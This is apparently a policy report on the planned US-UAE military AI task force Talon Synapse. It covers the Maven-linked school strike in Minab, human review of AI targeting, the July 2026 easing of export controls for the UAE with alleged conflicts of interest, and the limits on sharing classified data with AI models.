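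Within two weeks, American investigators reached a similar view of who was responsible. The Intercept, citing two US officials, reported on 11 March that a military inquiry had preliminarily found that the United States carried out the attack. CBS News' *Iran says a girls' school was hit by a deadly air strike* described a preliminary assessment that American forces had probably hit the school by mistake, possibly because of outdated intelligence. Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. The US government has not formally accepted responsibility.

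The school stood beside, or perhaps inside, a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, but it had looked like a separate site for years. According to a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), satellite images show that the school gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. American military records still listed the building as a Guard Corps facility.

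The evidence that AI was involved comes mainly from Bloomberg, which spoke to people who took part in the Pentagon's internal review. According to EconoTimes' summary of their account, Maven included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day, and some CENTCOM staff trusted its recommendations too much. Maven had cut the time needed to draw up a list of proposed targets from hours in earlier conflicts to minutes. Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site before the strike, an omission Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.

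If this account is right, the error began with an old record that nobody had corrected, and Maven passed it on. Analysts using the same records without AI might have made the same mistake, but they would have worked more slowly, leaving more time for someone to look at a recent picture. The case that Maven let the error through is therefore fairly strong, but the case that the children would have lived without Maven is weaker.

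The missing specialists may have mattered as much as the software. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, which called for mapping where civilians were in real time and studying the risks more closely before an attack. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). Current and former officials told Allam that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the previous year.

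The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its findings. It opened an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but delayed a related intelligence review, according to CNN reporting in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. More than 120 days after the attack, there was still no official account, the Associated Press reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Members of Congress demanded one on 13 July, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). By October, the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). It does not appear to have published the report since.

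According to Amnesty International USA, the chief executive of Anthropic, one of Maven's suppliers, said in an interview that he did not know whether or how the company's software had helped to select targets in Iran.

Of the reported attacks on schools and medical sites in the war, Cooper has connected only the one in Minab to American forces. The New York Times documented damage to 22 schools and 17 healthcare institutions. Cooper denied that American munitions had hit any of the 38 sites other than the Minab school. For one of those 38 sites, Airwars found that every source that named an attacker blamed the United States and Israel.

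### Does a person really decide?

The military has consistently answered worries about AI targeting as Cooper did at the April briefing, when he said, "Humans are always in the loop in this process." He has also said that people make the final decisions on targets and the use of force, according to Pulse's *CENTCOM Commander Highlights AI Role in Operation Epic Fury*. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led CENTCOM, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab. Bloomberg's account does not contradict them, since it describes software that informed a human decision.

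Critics mostly accept that a person approves each strike, but they doubt that the approval means much. Toh and Ayoub warn that commanders and operators, who are generally supposed to verify the software's targets independently, may become too willing to defer to it. Psychologists call this automation bias, in which people who use a usually reliable machine stop looking for its mistakes. Brennan, who is broadly positive about military AI, also argues that analysts need to know when to question its recommendations.

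The Minab case suggests that careful review may not be enough. A reviewer who checked Maven's recommendation against the military's own records would have found no discrepancy, because both listed the school as a Guard Corps facility. A useful check would have required a different source, such as a recent photograph or someone who knew the town. The phrase "a human in the loop" is therefore not very informative unless the military also explains what that person could see and how long they had. The share of Maven's recommendations that reviewers rejected would also help, but the Pentagon has not published it.

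Evidence from other wars suggests the same but is not conclusive. Toh and Ayoub report that inaccurate AI-generated intelligence about militants in Gaza informed Israeli strikes that killed scores of civilians. *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi's (2026) investigation for Airwars, found no evidence that early American uses of military AI in Somalia reduced civilian harm. According to its headline, harm increased when AI arrived. The software may not have caused the increase, since the number of strikes and the rules for approving them can change too. But the finding weakens the claim that better software alone will make war safer for civilians.

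CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes since Minab, according to another Bloomberg report, which The Yeshiva World summarised in *TARGETING OVERHAUL* in September 2026. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. The military also uses more public information about civilian activity and has tightened its procedures for refreshing old targets before a strike.

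These changes address the right problem, because a check against public information might well have revealed the school. But they are incomplete, because Maven still can't correct the military's official databases, so an outdated entry stays until a person changes it. The new warnings also come from the same system that some staff had already trusted too much, and analysts may now treat the absence of a warning as proof that a target is safe to hit.

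### The rules

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that weapons with autonomous functions be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, before development and again before the weapons enter service. Some defensive systems are exempt, including human-supervised ones that protect staffed bases from incoming missiles.

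The directive does not require a person to approve every attack, and it doesn't say how much judgement is "appropriate". The larger gap for Talon Synapse is that the directive covers weapons but not the software that recommends targets. Maven doesn't fire weapons itself, so if an analyst accepts its recommendation and a commander orders a cruise missile strike, the directive treats the missile much like any other guided weapon that a person has aimed. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw in Minab a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. By Bloomberg's account, however, the failure came earlier, when staff drew up the target list, and stricter rules on autonomous weapons would not have prevented it.

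The law of war does apply to that stage. Commanders must take feasible steps to verify that a target is military, whether the suggestion came from a person or a program. This duty sets no standard for the software, such as a minimum accuracy or review time. Toh and Ayoub consider the Biden administration's rules on AI risk inadequate and think that the Trump administration may weaken them further. They also note that the Pentagon has sharply cut its efforts to test major weapons systems and to assess risks to civilians.

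In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The order is mainly about adopting AI quickly and does not set out who must approve a strike. It also bears on the limits that AI companies place on their products. The Pentagon wants models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", as Toh and Ayoub quote it. Anthropic wanted to stop the military from using Claude to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or operate autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon gets its way, the only limits left will be the law and the Pentagon's own policies, which it can rewrite.

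None of the American rules binds the Emirati half of Talon Synapse. Directive 3000.09 applies to the Pentagon's own forces and staff, so it would not cover an Emirati officer who used the team's software to choose a target for an Emirati weapon. CENTCOM may already have used a tool like Maven to help Saudi Arabia develop targets and share intelligence against the Houthis in Yemen, according to a report cited by Brennan. The memorandum of understanding would be the obvious place for Washington and Abu Dhabi to agree on who must review the software's recommendations and who is responsible for mistakes.

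## The war with Iran and the easing of US export controls on the UAE, 2026

Iran had been attacking the UAE for months when CENTCOM announced Talon Synapse. Eighteen days before the announcement, the US Commerce Department made it much easier for the UAE to buy American chips and military goods. The department cited Emirati help in the war as one reason. Critics in Congress suspected that another was Tahnoon's investment in a company partly owned by President Trump's family. There is much less evidence that the task force was part of the same bargain.

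### Iranian attacks on the UAE

Iran began firing missiles and drones at the UAE on 28 February 2026, the day the United States and Israel started bombing Iran. By 10 May the Emirati defence ministry had reported intercepting 551 ballistic missiles, 2,265 drones and 29 cruise missiles. The attacks had killed 15 people and injured 245, including a few in Bahrain.

On 2 March the ministry gave a fuller count, which included the weapons its forces had not shot down. By then it had tracked 174 ballistic missiles and 689 drones. Its forces had shot down 161 of the missiles, and the other 13 had fallen into the sea. They had shot down 645 of the drones and missed 44, or about 6%. Outsiders have no good way to check these figures.

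A ceasefire took effect on 8 April, and the ministry added only 26 interceptions to its total over the next month. By July the ceasefire had collapsed, according to *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), an analysis in the American law and security journal Just Security. Emirati air defences were in action again on 12 July, Pavithran reported in Gulf News (*UAE air defences intercept missiles and drones amid ongoing threats*). In August the defence ministry said that two Iranian ballistic missiles aimed at shipping had fallen into the sea (Pavithran, *UAE Defence Ministry*). CENTCOM announced the task force, and hoped to launch it, while the UAE was under attack.

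Iran hit several sites that the Emirati economy depends on. In March a drone started a fire at the Ruwais industrial complex in Abu Dhabi, and the state oil company, ADNOC, shut down a 922,000-barrel-a-day refinery there. Drone attacks on the port of Fujairah interrupted some oil loading. Emirates Global Aluminium said restoring production at its Al Taweelah smelter might take a year. Debris from interceptions killed a man at the Habshan gas facilities on 3 April and, according to the Dubai government, started a fire at Jebel Ali port.

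Data centres were among the first targets. On 1 March Amazon's cloud business reported that "objects" had struck one of its Emirati data centres and set it on fire. Its servers in the UAE and Bahrain went offline in early March and were still offline when Just Security published its analysis in July. Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps said on 2 April that it had targeted an Oracle data centre in Dubai, but this claim doesn't establish that anything hit the building. The Guard Corps also released a video threatening Stargate UAE, the planned data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi.

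The UAE may have lost its main advantage in building data centres, which was speed, because of the war. Just Security estimated that before the war, developers there needed about 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt data centre, slightly less than in the United States. Its analysis then assumed a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5% of the investment per year. These assumptions seem modest for a country under missile attack, but they were enough to push the likely returns below those in the United States.

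The damage makes one of the task force's stated jobs, protecting critical infrastructure, more concrete. Software could help tell a drone from a light aircraft, identify which incoming weapon threatens the most important site, or predict where debris will fall so that workers can take cover. It could not make up for a shortage of interceptors. Many of the damaged sites belong to companies, so a military team would need data from companies such as ADNOC and Amazon as well as from the two armed forces. These possible uses and data needs are inferred from the damage, and CENTCOM has not described any of these uses.

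### The Emirati part in the campaign

The Emirati government has reported its own air defence in detail, but the evidence that it also attacked Iran comes from the press. According to DefenseScoop, Emirati forces took part in joint strikes on Iran's weapons, supplied data and intelligence, acted against Iran-linked networks in the UAE, and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that Emirati warplanes and drones had hit Iranian infrastructure, including a site on Lavan Island in the Gulf.

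American officials have confirmed the UAE's role in the war only in general terms. In its July export rule, the Commerce Department wrote that the UAE had "played a key role advancing U.S. interests" during Operation Epic Fury, which could mean anything from lending bases to carrying out airstrikes. If the press reports are right, the two armed forces were exchanging sensitive wartime data well before CENTCOM announced a joint team to work on such data with AI.

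### What the July rule changed

An American exporter has to check both its product and its customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology. Most items on the list have both civilian and military uses, and some are military items that the government considers less sensitive than major weapons. Depending on the product and the destination, the exporter may need no licence, have to apply for one, or be able to use a licence exception, which is a standing permission to export under certain conditions without applying for each sale.

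The bureau sorts countries into groups that determine which exceptions are available. Until July 2026 the UAE was in Group B, which made some exceptions available. It was also in Group D:3, for concerns about chemical and biological weapons, and Group D:4, for concerns about missile technology, which ruled out others. For instance, an American company could not use the exception for temporary exports to display a drone controlled as missile technology at an Emirati arms fair.

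On 10 July the bureau took the UAE out of both D groups and added it to Country Group A:5, whose members get the most generous exceptions. The change took effect that day without a public comment period, and the Federal Register published the full text on 14 July as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

For military goods, the main gain is an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which now lets approved Emirati buyers receive Commerce-controlled military items, some satellites and spacecraft, and equipment for oil production, desalination and nuclear power. The rule also lifted restrictions on American support for Emirati missile and drone programmes, a change the Bureau of Industry and Security stressed in its press release, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). Lifting them could help Anduril's drone venture with EDGE.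 But the Emirati government's approval doesn't extend to state-owned corporations, so EDGE would have to apply for its own approval to use STA.

The treatment of chips is more restrictive than A:5 status suggests. The bureau has lately enforced its licence requirement for advanced AI chips only for certain countries and for companies based in, or owned from, places such as China. Moving the UAE out of D:4 would therefore have freed chips for almost any Emirati buyer. To prevent this, the bureau kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted only approved recipients:

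| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips and servers | Military and other goods under STA |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces | No licence | Eligible |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence | Eligible |
| G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 | No licence until 6 April 2027 | Not eligible |
| MGX | Licence required, but the bureau intends to "favorably review" applications | Not eligible |
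| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Licence required unless approved | Not eligible unless approved |

The National Law Review (2026) argued that the press had exaggerated the change, because the rule widened licence exceptions but left the licensing requirements in place. That is a fair description of the rule for military goods, but the press was more accurate about chips, which an approved recipient can receive without a licence, as Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*.

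Several restrictions remain. Every end user of a shipment, not just the buyer, must be on the approved list. Approval does not override separate bans on particular users and uses. The rule does not cover weapons on the State Department's munitions list or classified information, which is protected under other laws.

Companies can apply to the bureau for approval, and it has promised a decision within 30 days, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The commerce secretary decides after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser, and the Pentagon has no formal role.

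The bureau expected the rule to spare it only about 50 licence applications a year, but a single licence can cover many chips. G42's approval in November 2025 covered up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best processors, and the new rule sets no limit on quantity.

### One shipment, before and after

Suppose an American supplier wants to send servers containing 1,000 Nvidia GB300 processors to a G42 data centre in Abu Dhabi. In June 2026 the sale would have gone roughly as follows:

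1. The supplier finds the servers on the control list and sees that they need a licence for the UAE.
2. It applies to the bureau, naming G42 and anyone else who will use the servers.
3. Officials from several departments review the application. They can refuse it, delay it or attach conditions.
4. If they approve, the supplier ships the servers, and G42 has to meet the conditions, such as security measures and regular reports.

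The third step could take a long time. In 2025 American officials were still debating whether to sell chips directly to Tahnoon's company months after Trump announced the AI partnership, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Middle East Eye, a news website.

The same supplier had much less to do after 10 July:

1. It finds the servers on the control list, as before.
2. It checks that G42, and every other end user, has approval to receive chips.
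3. It checks that the sale does not fall under one of the remaining bans, such as those on certain military uses.
4. It ships the servers and keeps its records.

No official has to review this sale in advance, so none can attach conditions to it. Small changes to the example would make a licence necessary again. MGX would still have to go through the older licensing process, though with a good chance of approval. G42 could not use STA to buy thermal cameras to guard the building, although Microsoft could use it to buy the same cameras for its own data centre.

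G42's exemption is also temporary. It expires on 6 April 2027 unless the bureau decides otherwise, and G42 and Core42 will have to apply for approval if they have not "become U.S. companies" by then, a phrase the bureau did not define. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42, according to Just Security. That would give Washington more power over the company, but would not in itself change who runs the data centres or has access to them.

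### Warnings inside the Commerce Department

The Trump administration ignored warnings from career staff when it approved the rule, according to Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access*. Politico relied on five unnamed sources, three of them former officials. Neither the staff reports nor any official assessment of the risks is public, so it's hard to judge how specific the warnings were.

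Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the banking committee, raised the issue with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in a letter of 5 August published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). She asked for any analysis of the risk that Chinese military or intelligence agencies could use G42's chips, and whether the Pentagon had taken part. She pointed out that the UAE belongs to none of the four international groups whose members coordinate export controls. Every other country in A:5 belongs to at least one. Warren called the UAE a leading hub for the illegal diversion of controlled technology to China and the Middle East.

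The UAE Embassy answers the point about membership by citing India, the first Major Defense Partner, which received A:5 status "by the same path". But India had already joined three of the four groups when Washington gave it A:5 status in 2018, which weakens the comparison.

The bureau's defence on diversion is that the UAE is "a regional leader" in trade controls and that an American export control officer works there with the Emirati authorities. The officer's presence is easy to confirm, but the bureau published no figures for inspections, seizures or diverted goods. Leading the region is also a low standard for a country that handles so much of the region's trade.

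### G42 and Huawei

The most serious allegation about G42 is that it provided Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, with technology that helped China extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. According to Middle East Eye, the Financial Times reported in October 2025 that US intelligence agencies had learned of this in 2022. Two of the newspaper's sources said the technology included software to optimise the missiles' flight. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, described the technology as "components" for targeting and flight systems. The allegation rests on anonymous accounts of secret intelligence, and it is unclear whether G42 knew how the technology would be used.

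G42 had other, better-documented ties to China. It built some of its own infrastructure with Huawei, according to *American National Security For Sale*, a partisan report by Senate Banking Democrats that draws mainly on newspaper investigations. Warren's letter cites a Wall Street Journal report that American agencies had intercepted communications showing that China hoped to use its relationship with G42 to steal American technology and AI algorithms. Those communications would not be evidence that G42 was willing to help.

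G42 responds that it has moved away from China and toward the United States. Around the end of 2023 it said it was phasing out Chinese hardware, and it later gave up its Chinese investments. It also scaled back work with certain Chinese companies, according to the technology site tbreak's *US-UAE military AI task force signals a strategic tech shift* (2026). These changes helped prepare the way for Microsoft's investment in April 2024, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board as part of the deal, The Jerusalem Post reported.

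An inspector could check whether the equipment was removed, and Microsoft and the US government have probably seen more than they have published, but there is no public inventory or independent audit. The sale of the Chinese investments is less reassuring than it sounds, because another Abu Dhabi investment firm, Lunate, took over G42's China fund. The Senate Democrats cite reporting that the move may have hidden the ties instead of ending them.

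If the missile allegation is true, the technology passed to Huawei before G42 promised to change, which helps G42's case. But it also exposes a gap in the current safeguards, because the reported technology included software, and a system that counts chips would not detect an engineer sending a file or explaining a method. This risk is more relevant to Talon Synapse than chip diversion, since its staff will presumably handle far more software and know-how than chips.

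### Chips that stay in Abu Dhabi

A Chinese company could also use American chips without moving them, by renting computing time in an Emirati data centre. American officials used to limit such remote access through conditions on export licences. Just Security pointed out that those limits don't apply to sales that no longer need a licence.

G42's main answer is the monitoring system it is building for American officials. The Senate Democrats object that by helping to design such systems, G42 helps set the standards by which others will judge it. This objection would be much weaker if American officials or an outside laboratory tested the system and published the results. G42's agreement with Microsoft is binding, unlike this voluntary system, but it relies on Microsoft, an investor in G42, to notice and act on many possible breaches.

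Lutnick promised "strong security guarantees" against diversion when the governments announced the Abu Dhabi campus (The National, *Trump AI diplomacy*, 2025). In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (November 2026), former officials alleged that his department had failed to act on evidence of smuggling. The same month, the department issued an interim rule to close a loophole in its chip controls, following a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang (Dille, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, 2026). Both developments make it harder to rely on the department to enforce Lutnick's guarantees, though neither shows that anyone diverted chips from the UAE.

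Supporters of the easing also argue that if Washington shut the UAE out, Abu Dhabi would turn to Beijing, while controlled access keeps it dependent on American technology. The Emirati ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, has said that his country is "all in on American tech" and is "not hedging". The argument has some force, since a country that builds its data centres around Nvidia chips can't easily switch, but it supports licensed sales better than it supports dropping the licences. Just Security found no new Emirati security commitments in return for the rule and no visible concessions on relations with China or Russia. The bureau mentioned only that the UAE had reaffirmed its promises to invest, including in American data centres.

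### Tahnoon's money and the Trump family

On 16 January 2025, four days before Trump's inauguration, a company backed by Tahnoon agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, one of the Trump family's main cryptocurrency businesses. The Wall Street Journal revealed the deal a year later, and a World Liberty spokesperson confirmed it to Fortune (Weiss, 2026, *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto*). The two associates of Tahnoon who signed the contract also held senior posts at G42.

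According to Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee, Trump family companies reportedly received at least $187 million up front, and the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy and a co-founder of World Liberty, received at least $31 million. The Democrats also report that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel, Martin Edelman, joined World Liberty's board after the investment.

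There were at least two more deals. MGX paid for its $2 billion investment in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, with USD1, a World Liberty stablecoin. A stablecoin is a digital token backed by dollars or similar assets, and its issuer normally keeps the interest on them. At 4%, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year, of which the Trump family would be due about $30 million, according to a Bloomberg estimate that the Democrats quote. In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Tahnoon and his co-investors also held 49% of the holding company for World Liberty's planned bank. A federal regulator had given the bank preliminary approval a few weeks before, according to The Block's *UAE ‘spy sheikh’ takes 49% stake in Trump family’s bank venture* (2026).

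Warren called the export rule "corrupt" on the day it came out, and she and other Senate Democrats asked for hearings, as CNBC reported in *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Citing Trump's financial disclosure, she said he had made $263 million from the World Liberty deal. In February, House Democrat Ro Khanna had opened an inquiry into Emirati money going to World Liberty. The Senate Democrats' report raises the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme and lists ten decisions that helped the UAE or companies linked to it.

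A World Liberty spokesperson told Fortune that any claim of a link between the deal and the administration's chip decisions was "100% false". Anna Kelly, a White House spokesperson, said that Trump's assets were in a trust managed by his children and that there were "no conflicts of interest". G42 did not immediately respond to Fortune.

The critics have a strong case despite Kelly's answer. In the ordinary sense of the term, an official has a conflict of interest when a public decision could bring him private gain, whether or not the money influences him. A trust run by Trump's children would not remove the conflict if he still receives the income, as Warren's reading of his disclosure suggests.

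The case that Tahnoon bought the export rule is weaker. G42 waited ten months after the $500 million World Liberty investment for its first large chip approval, a long delay if the money was meant to buy access to chips. The rule also benefited eight American technology companies, and Emirati help in the war is a plausible reason for the rule. Some of the ten decisions on the Democrats' list, such as scrapping the Biden administration's worldwide limits on chip exports, helped many countries besides the UAE. CNBC noted that nothing in the rule showed that the financial dealings had influenced it.

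The bureau's treatment of MGX is harder to explain. It left the company off the approved list but promised, in one sentence of the rule, to review its applications favourably. It gave no reason for singling out a company that Tahnoon chairs and that had brought World Liberty a great deal of business. This doesn't prove that the bureau made the promise in return for that business, but Congress has good reason to ask who requested the sentence.

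### Was the task force part of the deal?

No public source shows that the two governments negotiated the export rule and the task force together. The rule does not mention Talon Synapse, and CENTCOM's announcement does not mention the rule. DefenseScoop and tbreak each cover both decisions in a single article, but neither reports that they were negotiated together. AGSI calls the developments "mutually reinforcing", which is a judgement about their effects. The embassy, which has an interest in presenting them this way, says that together they show how much Washington trusts the UAE.

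The task force and the easing of export controls seem to have started separately. Cooper and Tahnoon discussed the task force in 2025, before the war. The push for A:5 status appears to have come later. According to a Wall Street Journal account summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access*, Emirati officials approached the White House after the fighting began and cited India as a precedent. The Commerce Department was responsible for the rule, and CENTCOM for the task force.

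The task force and the easing of export controls still have some links besides their timing. Tahnoon discussed the task force with Cooper and, according to Warren's letter, had also asked American officials for chips. Pentagon officials attended the working group on chip licensing in March. The war gave Washington a reason to reward the UAE and both armed forces a reason to work faster. Someone in Abu Dhabi or the White House may well have thought of the two projects as a package, but the simpler explanation is that the same war and the same close relationship helped both along.

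The rule could make the team's work easier in any case. Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, can now receive American AI servers without a licence. Under STA they can also receive many kinds of controlled technology, and American companies can show it to the agencies' Emirati staff, which US law treats as a form of export. But the team would still need separate permission to share anything classified.

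## What the joint team would do, and what it may share

CENTCOM did not name any software for Talon Synapse's three jobs, so the applications below are illustrations. They were chosen because 20 specialists could plausibly assemble them from existing products. All of them work much better with data from both countries, so American rules on sharing secrets will probably limit the team more than the technology will.

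### Intelligence support

One useful tool would let an analyst ask a question about, say, a missile site in southern Iran and search American and Emirati reports together, in English, Arabic and Persian. It would need the reports, their translations, and a label on each one showing who may read it. The tool would produce a short summary with links to its source reports. An analyst would check the summary and pass it to a commander or an air-defence unit.

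The Emirati half of the team could contribute a lot through its access and language skills. Byman's *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Allies and Partners* (2025), which drew on more than 35 interviews with American and allied officials and experts, found that partners often surpass the United States in both, and called languages a particular American weakness.

The software could invent a detail or miss an important report. Links to the sources help readers catch an invented detail, but not a missing report. The software could also count the same evidence twice. If an Emirati agency passed a rumour to the Americans and they repeated it in their own report, the software could present the two reports as confirmation of each other, although both rely on the same person.

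Analysts can catch this if they see the raw intelligence. A former official told Byman that sharing it lets agencies "check each other's homework". But agencies guard raw intelligence most closely because it can reveal the source.

AI could also ease an old problem with sharing data. Sir Stephen Lander, a former head of the British Security Service, said that some countries collect and store whole haystacks of data while others keep only the needles, so a partner used to needles may be swamped by a haystack. Software that searches millions of records would help a small service use a large one's data. This is one of the better arguments for a joint AI team over an ordinary exchange of reports.

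### A drone warning at a desalination plant

The UAE gets most of its drinking water from desalination plants, so a warning system for one of them is a natural example of infrastructure protection. The system would need flight plans, the positions of friendly drones, and radar tracks, which are the paths of individual moving objects such as airliners, birds or attack drones. The software would produce an alarm with a location and an estimated time of arrival. An air-defence crew would decide whether to fire, and the plant's duty manager would decide whether to send workers to shelter.

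All the numbers in this example are invented. The system receives 2,000 tracks a day, of which 2 are hostile. It catches 95% of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 1% of the other 1,998. That gives 1.9 real alarms a day on average and about 20 false ones, so only about 9% of alarms are real. If engineers cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, there are about 2 false alarms a day and about 49% of alarms are real.

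| Invented case, 2,000 tracks a day | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hostile tracks, 1% false-alarm rate | 1.9 | 20 | 9% |
| 2 hostile tracks, 0.1% false-alarm rate | 1.9 | 2 | 49% |
| 100 hostile tracks, 1% false-alarm rate | 95 | 19 | 83% |

The last row shows the same software as the first, but on the day of a mass attack. An alarm that is probably false one day may be probably real the next, even if the software hasn't changed, so the people on duty need to know the current threat level as well as the system's error rates.

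Testers have to use a realistic mix of hostile and harmless traffic. If they tried the first system on 1,000 hostile tracks and 1,000 harmless ones, it would give 950 real alarms and 10 false ones. They could truthfully report that 99% of its alarms were real, but at the plant only 9% would be.

False alarms are also much easier to measure than missed attacks. If the system processed about 3,000 harmless tracks, or a day and a half of traffic, without a false alarm, testers could be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate was no higher than 0.1%. To be equally confident that it caught at least 95% of hostile tracks, they would need to see it catch 59 in a row, which would take a month at two a day. Recordings of the thousands of drones and missiles that Iran has fired at the UAE would shorten this considerably. They may be among the most useful data the Emiratis can offer, if future attacks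 resemble past ones.

Twenty false alarms a day is more than one every 75 minutes. If each stopped work for ten minutes, the plant would lose over three hours a day, and people would soon start to ignore the siren. A simple check before the siren sounds would help. If a camera confirmed 95% of the real alarms and wrongly confirmed 10% of the false ones, the share of real alarms would rise from 9% to about 47%, nearly as much as with the better software. But the combined system would miss a hostile drone about every five days instead of every ten. Whether that is acceptable depends on what else protects the plant, and the engineers shouldn't make that choice alone.

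Infrastructure protection could also mean defending computer networks. Software could compare a power company's login records with the usual pattern and send unusual logins to a security team, which could lock the accounts involved. The software would miss an intruder who used a stolen password and behaved like the account's owner.

### Monitoring the region

Most large ships broadcast their identity and position. A monitoring tool could compare these broadcasts with coastal radar, satellite images and port records, and flag ships that switch off their transmitters, report a false position or linger near an oil terminal. It would produce a ranked list with a reason for each entry. A watch officer would then send a drone or patrol boat to look.

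The model is most likely to fail when normal behaviour changes. In wartime, honest captains may switch off their transmitters to avoid attack, and jamming of satellite navigation can make a ship appear miles from its real position. A model trained on peacetime traffic would flag many of these ships. An attacker could leave the transmitter on and behave like a fishing boat. The team would have to retrain the model often, using records of what the patrols found.

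Ship monitoring would be the easiest of the three jobs to start because commercial companies sell much of the data. It also fits the advice in *Guidelines for Advancing Transatlantic Defense Tech Collaboration* (Kliman, 2026) that the United States and Europe agree first on military AI that is further from the use of force, such as logistics, cyber defence and processing surveillance data. Drone warning is a harder case because its alarms may lead directly to a decision to fire.

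### How the United States shares a secret

Suppose an American drone photographs a missile launcher on the Iranian coast, and an Emirati member of the team needs the picture. Five things have to be in place:

1. A classification level. The three American levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, and they depend on how much harm a leak could do. Below them is controlled unclassified information, which isn't secret but still carries restrictions.
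2. A releasability marking, which shows which foreign countries may receive the picture. NOFORN means that no foreign national may see it. "REL TO USA, ARE" would allow the UAE, whose country code is ARE.
3. A disclosure decision. If the marking excludes the UAE, an authorised official has to get approval from the agency that produced the picture.
4. A security agreement, in which the UAE promises to protect what it receives. The Pentagon normally expects a general agreement covering all classified military information. Where none exists, the two governments can write the security terms into a memorandum of understanding for one programme.
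5. A network that both the sender and the recipient may use.

The UAE has bought advanced American weapons for decades, so some security agreement presumably already exists. The memorandum that CENTCOM said it still had to sign could add terms for AI.

AcqNotes' *Delegation of Disclosure Authority Letter (DDL)*, a guide for Pentagon purchasing staff, gives four basic criteria for disclosure. Disclosure must fit American foreign policy and security aims, and its benefit to the United States must at least equal the value of the information. The recipient must give security assurances, and officials may release only what the purpose requires. Commanders can delegate some of these decisions in a letter that sets out what a local official may release. Foreign nationals may not read the letter, so Emirati members of the team could not check what it allows them to see.

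If officials won't release a whole report, they can prepare a "tearline", a version without the most sensitive parts. Byman says this often takes a long time. US guidance asks officials to answer sharing requests within seven working days, and one US official told him that the process could take a day or a month. An attack drone can cross the Gulf in an hour or two, so the two countries would have to approve whole categories of warning data in advance.

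### What AI adds

The US rules for sharing military secrets with foreign governments date from a time when a secret was usually a document. The Department of Defense's *Disclosure of Classified Military Information to Foreign Governments and International Organizations* (1992) replaced a directive from 1984, and STIG Viewer's *Foreign National (FN) Systems Access* (2025), a copy of a Pentagon security checklist, still cites the 1992 directive. An official can cut a secret paragraph from a document and release the rest, but nobody can find the secrets in a trained AI model by reading the billions of numbers that make it up.

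Training adjusts those numbers to fit the training data, and a model can later reproduce parts of that data. German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe for the Pentagon's most closely guarded secrets*, warned that the right prompts could draw out the contents of any confidential file used in training. The cautious course is to give the model the same classification as the most secret material in its training data and share it only with countries that may see all of that material. A model has no good equivalent of a tearline, and the reliable way to remove a report is to retrain the model without it.

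A model trained on everything would also undermine the rule that people see only the secrets they need for their work. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs an AI company, told German that an analyst working on Iraq could ask such a model for the names of American agents in Asia. Emily Harding of CSIS called the problem a catch-22, because a model with enough information to do its job "knows too much".

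The Pentagon has nevertheless considered a plan to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train models on classified data in approved data centres, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data and would first test how well the models performed with unclassified material. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* described the resulting models as separate versions for military use. Such a model would be a poor choice for Talon Synapse unless all its training data could be released to the UAE.

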